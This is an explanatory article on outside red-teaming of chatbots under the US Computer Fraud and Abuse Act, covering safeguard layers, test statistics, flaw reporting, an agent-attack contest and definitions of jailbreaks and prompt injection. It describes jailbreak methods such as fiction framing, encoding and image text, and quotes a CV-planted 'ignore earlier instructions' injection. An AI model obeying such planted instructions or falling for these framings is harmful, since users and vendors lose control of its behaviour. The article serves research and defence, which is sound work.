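# Outside red-teaming of language models and the law of unauthorised access

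## Chatbots, outside testers and the US anti-hacking statute

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and report its flaws. People who red-team a chatbot try to get it to produce what its makers wanted to prevent, such as instructions for a weapon or a stranger's private data. Some work for the vendor, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the underlying language model. Others are outsiders, who in the United States have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking statute. It punishes certain kinds of unauthorised access to computers and lets victims sue.

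Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that in computer security, a red team is a group authorised to imitate an attack on an organisation's systems. AI researchers borrowed the term but use it more broadly, to include testing for many flaws unrelated to security and testing done with or without the vendor's consent.

### One message through a deployed chatbot

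A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. A vendor puts it online as part of a chain, with other programs running before and after it.

The first safeguard is often an input filter. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes a program named Guard that separately checks each request before it reaches the model and each answer before it reaches the user. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller AI systems that detect a request for help with a restricted task or a harmful output. On Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable line for general use, classifiers check every request. They also check whatever else the model reads, such as files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched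 models in your conversation with Fable models* warns.

When a message passes the filter, the vendor's software places a system prompt in front of it before it reaches the model. The system prompt contains standing instructions, such as to discuss only cookery or to refer legal questions to a lawyer. *Mitigating the OWASP Top 10 For Large Language Models Applications* (2026) sets out a design in which the model receives the user's question together with a "commanding prompt" and some context. The instructions and the question are both text, and the model's training determines how much weight it gives the instructions.

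The model itself may then refuse, because its developer trained it to decline certain requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can make the model more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two users who type the same words may therefore get different answers.

Some chatbots can also use tools, such as a search engine or a customer database. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which the model writes a structured request, separate software turns it into a call to the outside service, and the result goes back to the model as further input. This separation matters for the law because a message that leads software to open a database causes a different event inside the vendor's computers from one that only produces an odd sentence.

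The output filter runs last. If an answer breaks one of Guard's rules, Guard can send the model an internal request to repair it, then check and release the new version, or it can return a fixed text instead. Anthropic's classifiers can cut an answer off after it has begun.

Users see little of this beyond their message, the answer and any notices the vendor chooses to show. Vendors usually hide the system prompt. On Fable models, Anthropic displays a notice when a classifier has sent a request to a less capable model, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. If developers connect their own software to Fable without setting up this fallback, a blocked request returns the reason it was stopped in a response with the code 200, which normally means that a web request succeeded. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, however, a hidden safeguard altered its answers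 to requests that looked like distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Makes Claude Fable Guardrails Visible After Apology* (2026) reports that researchers objected because silent changes could distort their evaluations, and that the company apologised and made the safeguard visible.

Outsiders therefore have trouble working out where a refusal came from. According to Longpre and colleagues, a filter may have caught the input, the model may have declined, or the interface may have suppressed the answer. Testers who get past a refusal often cannot tell which of these they bypassed.

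### Outside testers, sorted by permission

The anti-hacking statute turns on authorisation, so the useful way to sort outside testers is by what the vendor has allowed them to do.

Some outside testers work under contract or a similar arrangement. OpenAI ran a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing for GPT-6 Astra (a jailbreak is user input that makes a model produce what it was meant to refuse). A government body can be in much the same position as a hired firm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5. Such testers face little legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) as long as they stay within what they agreed with the owner of the computers.

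A vendor may instead set up a programme that people can join or that it opens to a chosen group. In the same post Anthropic announced one for people who believe they have found a cybersecurity jailbreak in Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers send reports to companies. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. Such permission is limited to the programme's scope. An invitation to report cybersecurity jailbreaks does not obviously cover testing what the same model tells teenagers about dieting. Longpre and colleagues also complain that researcher access programmes are underfunded and favour people with connections to the company.

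Many testers have an ordinary account, which lets them use the chatbot but gives them no special permission to test it. Longpre and colleagues credit outside research on released products with many discoveries, including weaknesses in languages with little training text. They also found that the leading companies' terms of service, as of early 2024, prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. The immediate risk for these testers is losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues cite Marcus and Southen, who reported in 2024 that this had happened to researchers doing good-faith work, without warning or a chance to appeal.

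Testers are most exposed when they carry on after the vendor has shut them out, for example by opening a second account when the first is suspended. The standard example from the courts is a business called Power Ventures. It ran a website that gathered a user's social-media contacts on one page, and it caused promotional messages to go out on Facebook. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held the firm liable under the CFAA because it continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter, as Smith (2026) recounts in the same court's later opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

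A shut-out of that kind targets a person or a firm, whereas a chatbot's refusal applies to one message and leaves the account open. The vendor may even suggest trying again. Anthropic, for example, tells Fable users that they can edit and resend a blocked message.

Some testers are hard to classify. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The US government learned of their report and imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for all users for more than two weeks. Amazon was one of Anthropic's partners in a security programme, but Anthropic does not specify whether the researchers were testing under that programme, under another arrangement, or as customers.

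### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

Histories of the CFAA tend to begin with the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager gets into the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, mistakes it for a game and almost starts a world war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David and reportedly asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) tells the story with some caution, since Congress had been interested in computer crime since at least the 1970s.

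The Act that Congress passed in 1984 covered only the taking of national security or financial information and trespass into government computers. The Department of Justice complained that the Act made prosecution difficult, and in 1986 Congress rewrote much of it, adding offences of computer fraud, damage and trafficking in passwords.

The original Act covered people who had permission to access a computer but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". In 1986 Congress replaced this wording with "exceeds authorized access". Courts disagreed about what that phrase meant until the Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021).

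Congress later widened the statute, according to the amendment notes in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of the federal criminal code. In 1994 it added the right to bring a private lawsuit. In 1996 it replaced the term "Federal interest computer" with "protected computer" and created the offence that now matters most to testers, § 1030(a)(2)(C). In 2008 it removed the requirement that the conduct involve an interstate or foreign communication.

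Section 1030(a)(2)(C) applies to a person who:

1. acts "intentionally";
2. "accesses a computer";
3. does so "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access";
4. "thereby obtains" information;
5. obtains it "from any protected computer".

The first element is easier to prove than it looks because the intent concerns only the access. A federal appeals court held in 2007, in a case cited by the Congressional Research Service, that prosecutors need not show that the defendant wanted to steal, defraud or harm. A tester therefore cannot defeat this element by showing that they wanted to expose a dangerous product. The section also has no exemption for research, although it exempts the lawfully authorised work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

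For the third element, the statute does not define "without authorization". It defines exceeding authorised access as accessing a computer with authorisation and using that access to obtain or alter information "that the accesser is not entitled so to obtain or alter", but it does not specify how to determine what a person is entitled to.

Section 1030(a)(5) punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. It also punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, either recklessly causes damage or causes both damage and loss. The CFAA counts it as damage when a system, a program, data or other information loses some of its integrity or becomes less available.

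Federal prosecutors and private plaintiffs can both invoke these provisions. In a prosecution, the government must prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. A first offence under § 1030(a)(2) carries up to one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the defendant acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, acted to further another crime or a tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

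A private suit needs no prosecutor. Under § 1030(g) anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may ask a court for compensation and for an order to stop, normally within two years. The plaintiff must also show one of five listed kinds of harm, in practice most often a loss of at least $5,000 within one year. Smith accordingly adds loss to the list of what a company must prove when it sues under § 1030(a)(2). (That list, which the court took from a decision of 2009, still includes the interstate-communication condition that Congress struck out in 2008.)

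Courts give the words of the CFAA the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Most published rulings on them come from civil cases, so a dispute between two companies can determine what counts as a crime for everyone else. The Ninth Circuit resolves real ambiguities in the statute in the defendant's favour, even when only money is at stake, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal statute.

### Why a chatbot runs on a "protected computer"

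The statute defines a "protected computer" as one "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", with special categories for banks, the federal government and voting systems. The definition does not depend on security measures such as passwords or firewalls. Courts have taken it to include any computer connected to the internet. The Congressional Research Service notes that it covers smart appliances and fitness trackers, and that one court applied it to the servers that stored a large social network's member data.

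The servers behind an online chatbot easily meet the CFAA's definition of a "protected computer", whether the vendor owns or rents them, because they receive messages over the internet and answer users in many states and countries. Moving them abroad would change little, since the definition includes foreign computers whose use affects American commerce or communication. If the vendor hires its model from another company, that company's servers qualify too. A tester will therefore hardly ever escape the CFAA by disputing this element.

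Suppose a vendor has built its chatbot never to state the dose of a certain drug. A woman logs in to her own ordinary account and asks for the dose, and the chatbot refuses. She rewrites the question as a scene in a novel, and the chatbot gives her the number. She intentionally sent a message to a protected computer and read information that the vendor meant to withhold, but she used no one else's password and opened no file. The question is whether her message took her into a part of the computer that was closed to her, or only drew an unwanted answer from a chatbot she was entitled to question.

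## How outsiders test a deployed chatbot

The woman who asked for the drug's dose got it on her second message. This shows that the chatbot can state the figure, but not how often it would, whether the figure was right, or whether someone who wasn't trying to get it would ever see it. A tester who wants to answer those questions has to make a few decisions before sending the first prompt.

### Choosing the harm and defining failure

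*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team works. By October 2024, the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products. It is an in-house team, but outsiders can copy much of what it does. The team starts from a possible real-world harm and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. Starting from a clever attack and seeing what it breaks is less likely to reveal problems that matter outside the test.

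Testers can narrow their choice of tests by considering what the product can do and where people use it. If a small model can't read base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, testing it with encoded requests wastes time. The same model carries more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write a story.

The tester also has to decide whom to imitate. Microsoft's team plays both attackers and ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, and it regards harmful output as probably worse when an innocent user triggers it. In the drug example, asking plainly as someone with a headache is a different test from disguising the question as fiction, even if the chatbot gives the same number both times.

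The tester next needs a rule for what counts as failure. The tester might count any answer that gives a number of milligrams, but this leaves unclear whether to count a range, a quotation from a leaflet or a wrong dose. A wrong dose could hurt someone more than the right one, yet it is not the information that the vendor tried to withhold. The tester should decide how to count such cases before reading the answers, because afterwards it is tempting to stretch the rule to fit them.

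A written threshold helps, but it does not settle every dispute. The Youth AI Safety Institute, run by the American advocacy group Common Sense Media, tests AI products for children. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, applies a 95% threshold to five severe harms that it calls red lines. The institute and OpenAI still disagreed about Study Hours, a period set by parents in which ChatGPT is meant to guide pupils through a problem instead of giving them the answer. Testers found that a teenager could easily leave this mode and counted that as a failure, but Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports that OpenAI had built in the exit on purpose. More testing could not have resolved the disagreement, because both sides agreed on what the software did.

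### Writing, varying and repeating prompts

Testers usually start with plain requests in the words a real user would choose. They then vary these requests, commonly by rewording, translating or encoding them, using role play, or spreading a request over several messages so that none looks alarming alone. Some products can be tested in other ways too. Microsoft's team tested a model that accepted both text and pictures, and found that it usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the same instructions appeared as words on an image.

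Simple methods of this kind often worked as well as mathematical attacks, and sometimes better. Mathematical attacks calculate how small changes in the input would change the model's output, which typically requires full access to the model. Most commercial vendors do not give outsiders that access, but outsiders can still use the simple methods through the chat window.

Software can do much of the work. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, supplies sets of prompts, converts them into other forms, runs automated attacks by one model on another, and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues use it to test more widely, but people still choose the risks and design the attacks.

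Testers need to repeat prompts because a chatbot picks its words partly at random. It can refuse a prompt and then answer the same one a minute later. When Microsoft's team looked for gender bias in an image generator, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

### What repetition proves

Suppose a prompt has probability *p* of producing a certain output on each attempt, and no attempt affects the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail to produce it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing the output at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

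If a prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a particular output, a tester who sends it 30,000 times has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.9999^30,000) of seeing that output at least once. The table gives the chance for other numbers of attempts, and the highest rate that remains plausible if the output never appears.

| Attempts | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 output at least once | Upper limit on the true rate if it never appears |
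|---|---|---|
| 520 | 5% | about 1 in 170 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 63% | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 33,000 |

A vendor can fairly reply that anyone who tries 30,000 times will get something odd. OpenAI made a similar complaint in 2024, saying The New York Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to make ChatGPT reproduce its articles. But a popular chatbot has so many conversations that even rare outputs can appear often. If an output had the same one-in-10,000 chance of appearing in ordinary conversations as in testing, it would appear about 10,000 times in 100 million conversations. OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users for ChatGPT in September 2026.

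That calculation assumes that every conversation contains the same prompt, but most people may never send anything like it. If one conversation in 1,000 contains such a request, the expected number of appearances falls from 10,000 to 10. Almost nobody will type an elaborately disguised request by accident, although people may copy it once someone posts it online. A tester who wants to make claims about ordinary users therefore learns more from repeating a plain question than a contrived one.

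A single hit is also a poor guide to frequency. If a tester gets one hit in 30,000 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 1.2 million to one in 5,400. A tester who publishes the hit without the number of attempts gives readers no way to estimate the rate.

If *n* attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for studies of more than 30 patients in which nobody suffered the suspected side effect. The rule gives the failure rate *p* that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A vendor could truthfully report no failures in 30,000 attempts, and 100 million similar conversations might still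 produce as many as 10,000 failures.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each one based on the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with no shared history, preferably with a different tester. Prompts written from the same template aren't fully independent either. By Kaur's approximate correction, 1,000 prompts in families of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 526 unrelated ones. The vendor of a live product may also change the model partway through the run.

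Few outsiders can test a chatbot with an enormous number of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a partial substitute, which is to estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour, measure how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases, and extend the trend. Forecasts from 900 samples to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. These forecasts are rough, but 900 attempts that never produced the behaviour would, on their own, rule out only rates above about one in 300.

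### Grading the answers and keeping a log

A person or a program then has to apply the rule to thousands of answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that a language model can grade simple matters, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where they use experts. In the test of ChatGPT for teenagers, clinical reviewers flagged the prompts for which a good answer would name a crisis resource.

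Graders' mistakes follow patterns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples from earlier studies. Two automated graders often judged one type of safe response, common in Anthropic's Claude 2.1, to be harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. Another grader counted answers that contained only a technical marker as successful attacks. In the drug example, an automated grader might well miss a dose written out in words and flag a page number. A person who checked a sample of the verdicts, including some apparent refusals, would catch both errors.

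The log should be detailed enough for a stranger to repeat the exercise. It should include the full conversations, dates, account settings and product version, and the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. It should also include account history, which may affect the results. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no parental alerts from more than a dozen newly linked accounts on which testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but did receive alerts from accounts with weeks of such conversations. For Anthropic's Fable models, the tester should also record the label that names the model behind each answer.

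Even companies make the mistake of counting prompts instead of responses. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore know how many prompts could cause trouble but can't calculate the rate of harmful responses, which matters to users because responses are what they receive.

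### Reporting the flaw and testing the repair

A tester with a good log may still not know where to send it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard flaw reports, and *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) turned the idea into a working form. *FLARE-AI* drew on a survey of 12 existing reporting systems and consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which channel covered their flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One asked for seven pieces of information and another for 53.

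Much of the trouble comes from reporting forms designed for conventional security bugs. Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities, for example, sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. The proposal defines a flaw more broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot's dangerous dieting advice to a teenager would count as a flaw.

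The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. The answers determine which questions follow. Reporters can fill in up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory. Developers had told the team they needed to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, but most existing forms collect only the model's name.

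The form then produces a file that software can read. The reporter can send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once, or download it without sending it to anyone. Reporting to several developers is useful because the same prompt often works on rival products, and there is little evidence that companies pass reports on to competitors. Reports about sexual images of children follow a separate process because in many places even possessing the evidence is a crime.

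It is uncertain how much the form will help. Its designers tested it with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs. They also acknowledge that a central channel for unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, and that a better form does not reduce a researcher's legal liability. A tester who reports a flaw still describes in writing how they got past a safeguard.

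After a repair, the tester runs the original prompts again and adds new variations, because the vendor may have blocked only the original wording without fixing the weakness. Harmless questions are also worth including, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss a drug at all would otherwise pass the test despite being useless to a pharmacist. Microsoft's team repeatedly attacked and repaired its Phi-3 models, and warns that repairs can introduce new risks.

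### A public competition and a test with teenagers' accounts

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a public contest in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents, language models that can use tools to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers built 44 simulated workplaces and ran them on 22 models, whose names they hid from contestants. Each workplace had a forbidden result, such as leaking a patient's records. Automated graders judged entries first, and government experts could review verdicts on appeal. Prizes totalled $171,800.

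Contestants made about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which over 62,000 succeeded. They got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour. Contestants could type an attack into the chat or plant instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. Planted instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and typed attacks in 5.7%.

Participants succeeded in 12.7% of sessions overall, but a session could contain many attempts, and about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. A headline could accurately use either figure. Both come from people competing for money against the models of spring 2025, which is very different from how an ordinary customer uses a chatbot.

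The organisers later picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one try per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 tries, most models broke them in nearly every scenario. This jump is unsurprising given the repetition formula, since an attack that works 40% of the time has a more than 99% chance of working at least once in ten tries.

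The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the finished product on a smaller scale. In July and early August 2026, its testers sent prompts to ChatGPT from accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. On 18 August, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for such accounts. The testers then reran the prompts on the same kinds of accounts, sending more than 4,000 in total.

Some protections held, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play, but others seemed to get worse. Writing for the institute, Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that where reviewers thought a crisis resource was warranted, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of responses before the launch and 23% after. The share that directed the user to a specific doctor or mental health worker also dropped, from 68% to 58%. In its summary, the institute says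 that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" warranted crisis referrals after the launch. That sounds much milder than failing to name a hotline 77% of the time, presumably because the summary counts more kinds of answer as a referral.

The institute takes money from the industry it tests, including from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*. The institute says it keeps complete editorial independence, and in this case it gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk".

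### What hired testers can see and do

OpenAI has brought in outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Invited testers may get access to a model before the public does, as contestants in the Gray Swan competition did with several models. A company can also tell hired testers which version they have, keep it unchanged during the test, and switch off a filter so they can test the model without it. An invitation does not guarantee any of this, and the Gray Swan contestants did not know whose model they were attacking.

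For many questions, testers learn more from an ordinary account, which shows them the complete product with all its filters running. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* explains that the institute's staff use test accounts set to a particular age instead of sending scripted messages through an API, which connects other software directly to a model. Test accounts come closer to what a teenager would encounter, but they take longer to run, and the institute concedes that a researcher with a test account is still not a teenager using the product in daily life.

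An account holder cannot see how the company's systems are working, and OpenAI's reply to the institute relied largely on this. The company said that much of the alert testing took place before the parents' and teenagers' accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler answers that testers also saw failures well after that window. Another of the institute's tests looks more open to objection, because it lasted a week and OpenAI says that its system can take up to two weeks to estimate a user's age. In that test, the testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults, dropping hints that the user was a child, and ChatGPT never switched them to the teenage version.

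OpenAI also said that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to users under 18 during the same period. This need not contradict the institute's finding, because a count across all young users can rise when more of them raise the subject, even if the share of good answers to a fixed set of prompts falls. Neither the institute nor any other outsider with an ordinary account can check OpenAI's data.

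Outsiders also find it harder to interpret a failed attack, because the chatbot may be safe or the attack may be weak. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Account holders seldom have such a model, but Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build them for comparison.

The difference in permission is clearest when the target is the software around the model. In one operation on its employer's computers, Microsoft's team scanned the services behind a video-processing product, found an outdated component and built a video file that could make the system access its own internal network. An outsider who did the same without permission would face a far more familiar problem under the CFAA than one who persuades a chatbot to answer a question. Outsiders who use only the chat window can still breach the vendor's terms, for example by giving a false birth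 date or sending a flood of automated messages.

### Whether the results can be compared

Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined cases from industry and the research literature and found no settled meaning for "red-teaming". They accept that the term may be useful as a loose label for many kinds of work to reduce harm, but they argue that offering red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

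Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, object on more technical grounds to how researchers often rank models or methods by attack success rate, the share of attacks or goals that succeeded. One study gave its own method a rate of 89% and a rival method 31%, but it took one answer per request from the rival and 392 from its own method, which counted as successful if the best of them was. With that many tries, a prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% on an older open model by sending it plain harmful requests 50 times each, with the randomness turned up. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

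The test requests can also be flawed. One published set of "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a vendor's rules would forbid. Grading errors can distort a ranking even when the requests are sound. In one worked example, two systems each fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's answers. Yet one system appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%, because the grader overcounts failures for the first and undercounts them for the second. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) adds that studies disagree about what harmfulness is, and that people in different cultures may judge the same answer differently.

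Practitioners usually reply that red-teaming was never meant to produce rankings. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it from benchmarking, in which every model answers the same fixed questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare but cover only harms that somebody has already thought of. Chouldechova and colleagues largely agree, and they exempt from their criticism any red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", where the aim is only to produce one real example.

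Kaur defends the numbers, within limits. If a model failed 1% of the time, 520 independent prompts would produce no failures only about 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. If the model failed once in 10,000 times, the same test would produce no failures 95% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate. Kaur also thinks the success rate is the wrong number to report for a skilled attack. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold. If it instead works on 85% of safe models, a failed attack lowers those odds by a factor of only 1.5, even though its success rate against unsafe models is still 90%.

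These criticisms barely apply to a transcript that other people can reproduce. The woman with the drug question can show that the chatbot gave her the dose without measuring a success rate. But the claim that ChatGPT became worse at naming hotlines is a comparison, so it depends on the number of cases and on consistent grading. A fall from 33% to 23% could easily be chance with 100 independent responses in each round, but chance would be a very unlikely explanation with 1,000.

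## Red-teaming, jailbreaking, prompt injection and hacking

The woman who got a drug's dose by asking for a scene in a novel jailbroke the chatbot. If she did it to find a flaw and report it, she was also red-teaming. If the instruction not to state the dose was in the vendor's system prompt, many security specialists would also call her message a prompt injection. Whether she hacked anything is a legal question that can't be decided from the other three labels.

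### What each word describes

Red-teaming is an activity defined by its purpose. A safety researcher, a novelist researching a detail and a poisoner could all send the woman's second message verbatim, but only the researcher would be red-teaming. Red-teaming techniques also vary. Microsoft's team was red-teaming when it attacked a video-processing product through an outdated component, without manipulating a model.

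Official sources do not always use "red teaming" consistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems. The current edition (NIST, 2025) lists "targeted expert red teaming" among the ways to evaluate a model's defences, but "automated model-based red teaming" among the techniques for attacking a model. Criminals could use the automated technique as easily as researchers could.

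NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the system's main user and needs only the ability to send it prompts.

NIST sorts manual jailbreaks by the weakness they exploit. Some rely on competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to decline dangerous requests, and a prompt can set these two aims against each other. The scene in a novel did this, and so does an instruction never to use words of refusal. Other jailbreaks work because safety training covers less than the rest of the model's training. A model may have learned to read Morse code without any dangerous requests in Morse appearing in its training, so it may answer a question in Morse that it would refuse in English.

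Prompt injection is a technique for overriding the vendor's instructions. In a direct injection, the user types the text that overrides them. In an indirect one, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker must control that page or email but doesn't need an account with the chatbot. The victim is often the chatbot's user, who typed nothing unusual.

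Hacking, in the legal sense, is entering a computer without permission. The CFAA's terms for it are access "without authorization" and "exceeds authorized access". A firm that breaks into a client's network at the client's request is not hacking in this sense, even if it uses the same tools as a thief. Logging in to a stranger's email with a stolen password is hacking, even though the software works as intended.

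### Where the definitions disagree

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, keeps a widely used list of the main risks in applications built on language models. The list's entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection. NIST instead treats jailbreaks and direct prompt injections as overlapping kinds of direct prompting attack.

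OWASP's and NIST's definitions differ when a developer sends the drug question to a model with no system prompt. If role play gets past the refusal, both organisations would call it a jailbreak, and OWASP would also call it a prompt injection. It fits NIST's definition of direct injection poorly, because that definition has the user adding text to higher-trust instructions, and here there are none. Prompt injection can also occur without a jailbreak. A user who gets a translation service to answer a letter instead of translating it has overridden the vendor's instructions without asking for anything the model would refuse.

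NIST applies its own scheme inconsistently. It defines a jailbreak as something the main user does, but it also lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker is someone else.

OWASP and NIST also differ on accidents. OWASP's example of an unintentional prompt injection is a company that puts an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI. An applicant who doesn't know this triggers the instruction by asking a chatbot to improve a CV for the job. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker wants, so an applicant who only wants a better CV has no obvious place in its taxonomy.

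OWASP has also changed its definition of prompt injection. SC Media reports that the organisation described it narrowly in 2023, tying it closely to jailbreaks, and had widened the description by 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's August 2026 edition defines prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. Read literally, that definition would include many cases where ordinary input produces unexpected behaviour.

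Definitions this broad make counting difficult. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), OWASP based its 2026 list on a vote among practitioners and a record of 6,639 classified incidents. Prompt injection came first overall, but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the categories also overlap, and an injection that leaks a customer's file could equally be recorded as a disclosure of sensitive information.

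The legal paper *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (Kilovaty, 2024) uses "prompt injection" for prompts that get past restrictions on what a chatbot will generate. NIST would call these prompts jailbreaks. Kilovaty also describes the restrictions as "hard-coded", which suits a separate filter better than a refusal the model learned in training.

### How a database mistakes data for a command

Security specialists often explain prompt injection by comparing it with an older attack, SQL injection. SQL is a language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a clinic has a badly designed website where patients type their name to see their next appointment. When Ann types hers, the website's program pastes it into a command:

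`SELECT appointment FROM patients WHERE name = 'Ann'`

The database looks for rows in which the name is Ann and returns the appointment. The quotation marks tell it where the name starts and stops. Now a visitor types `Ann' OR 'a'='a` into the same box, and the program pastes that in:

`SELECT appointment FROM patients WHERE name = 'Ann' OR 'a'='a'`

The visitor's first quotation mark ends the name early, so the database reads what follows as part of the command. For each row, it checks whether the name is Ann or "a" equals "a". The second condition is always true, so the website shows the visitor every patient's appointment.

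Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the name separately:

`SELECT appointment FROM patients WHERE name = ?`

The database fixes the structure of the command before it processes the name. If the visitor tries the same trick, the database searches for a patient whose name is the entire string `Ann' OR 'a'='a` and finds no one. It does not have to recognise the attack, because it treats whatever the visitor types only as a name.

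### Why a language model has no such boundary

A chatbot's software also joins the vendor's instructions to text from somebody else. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter's system that tells a model to score a CV against a job's requirements, then adds the CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction, much as the visitor's did at the clinic. NIST calls prompt injection and SQL injection similar because in both cases data and instructions arrive through the same channel.

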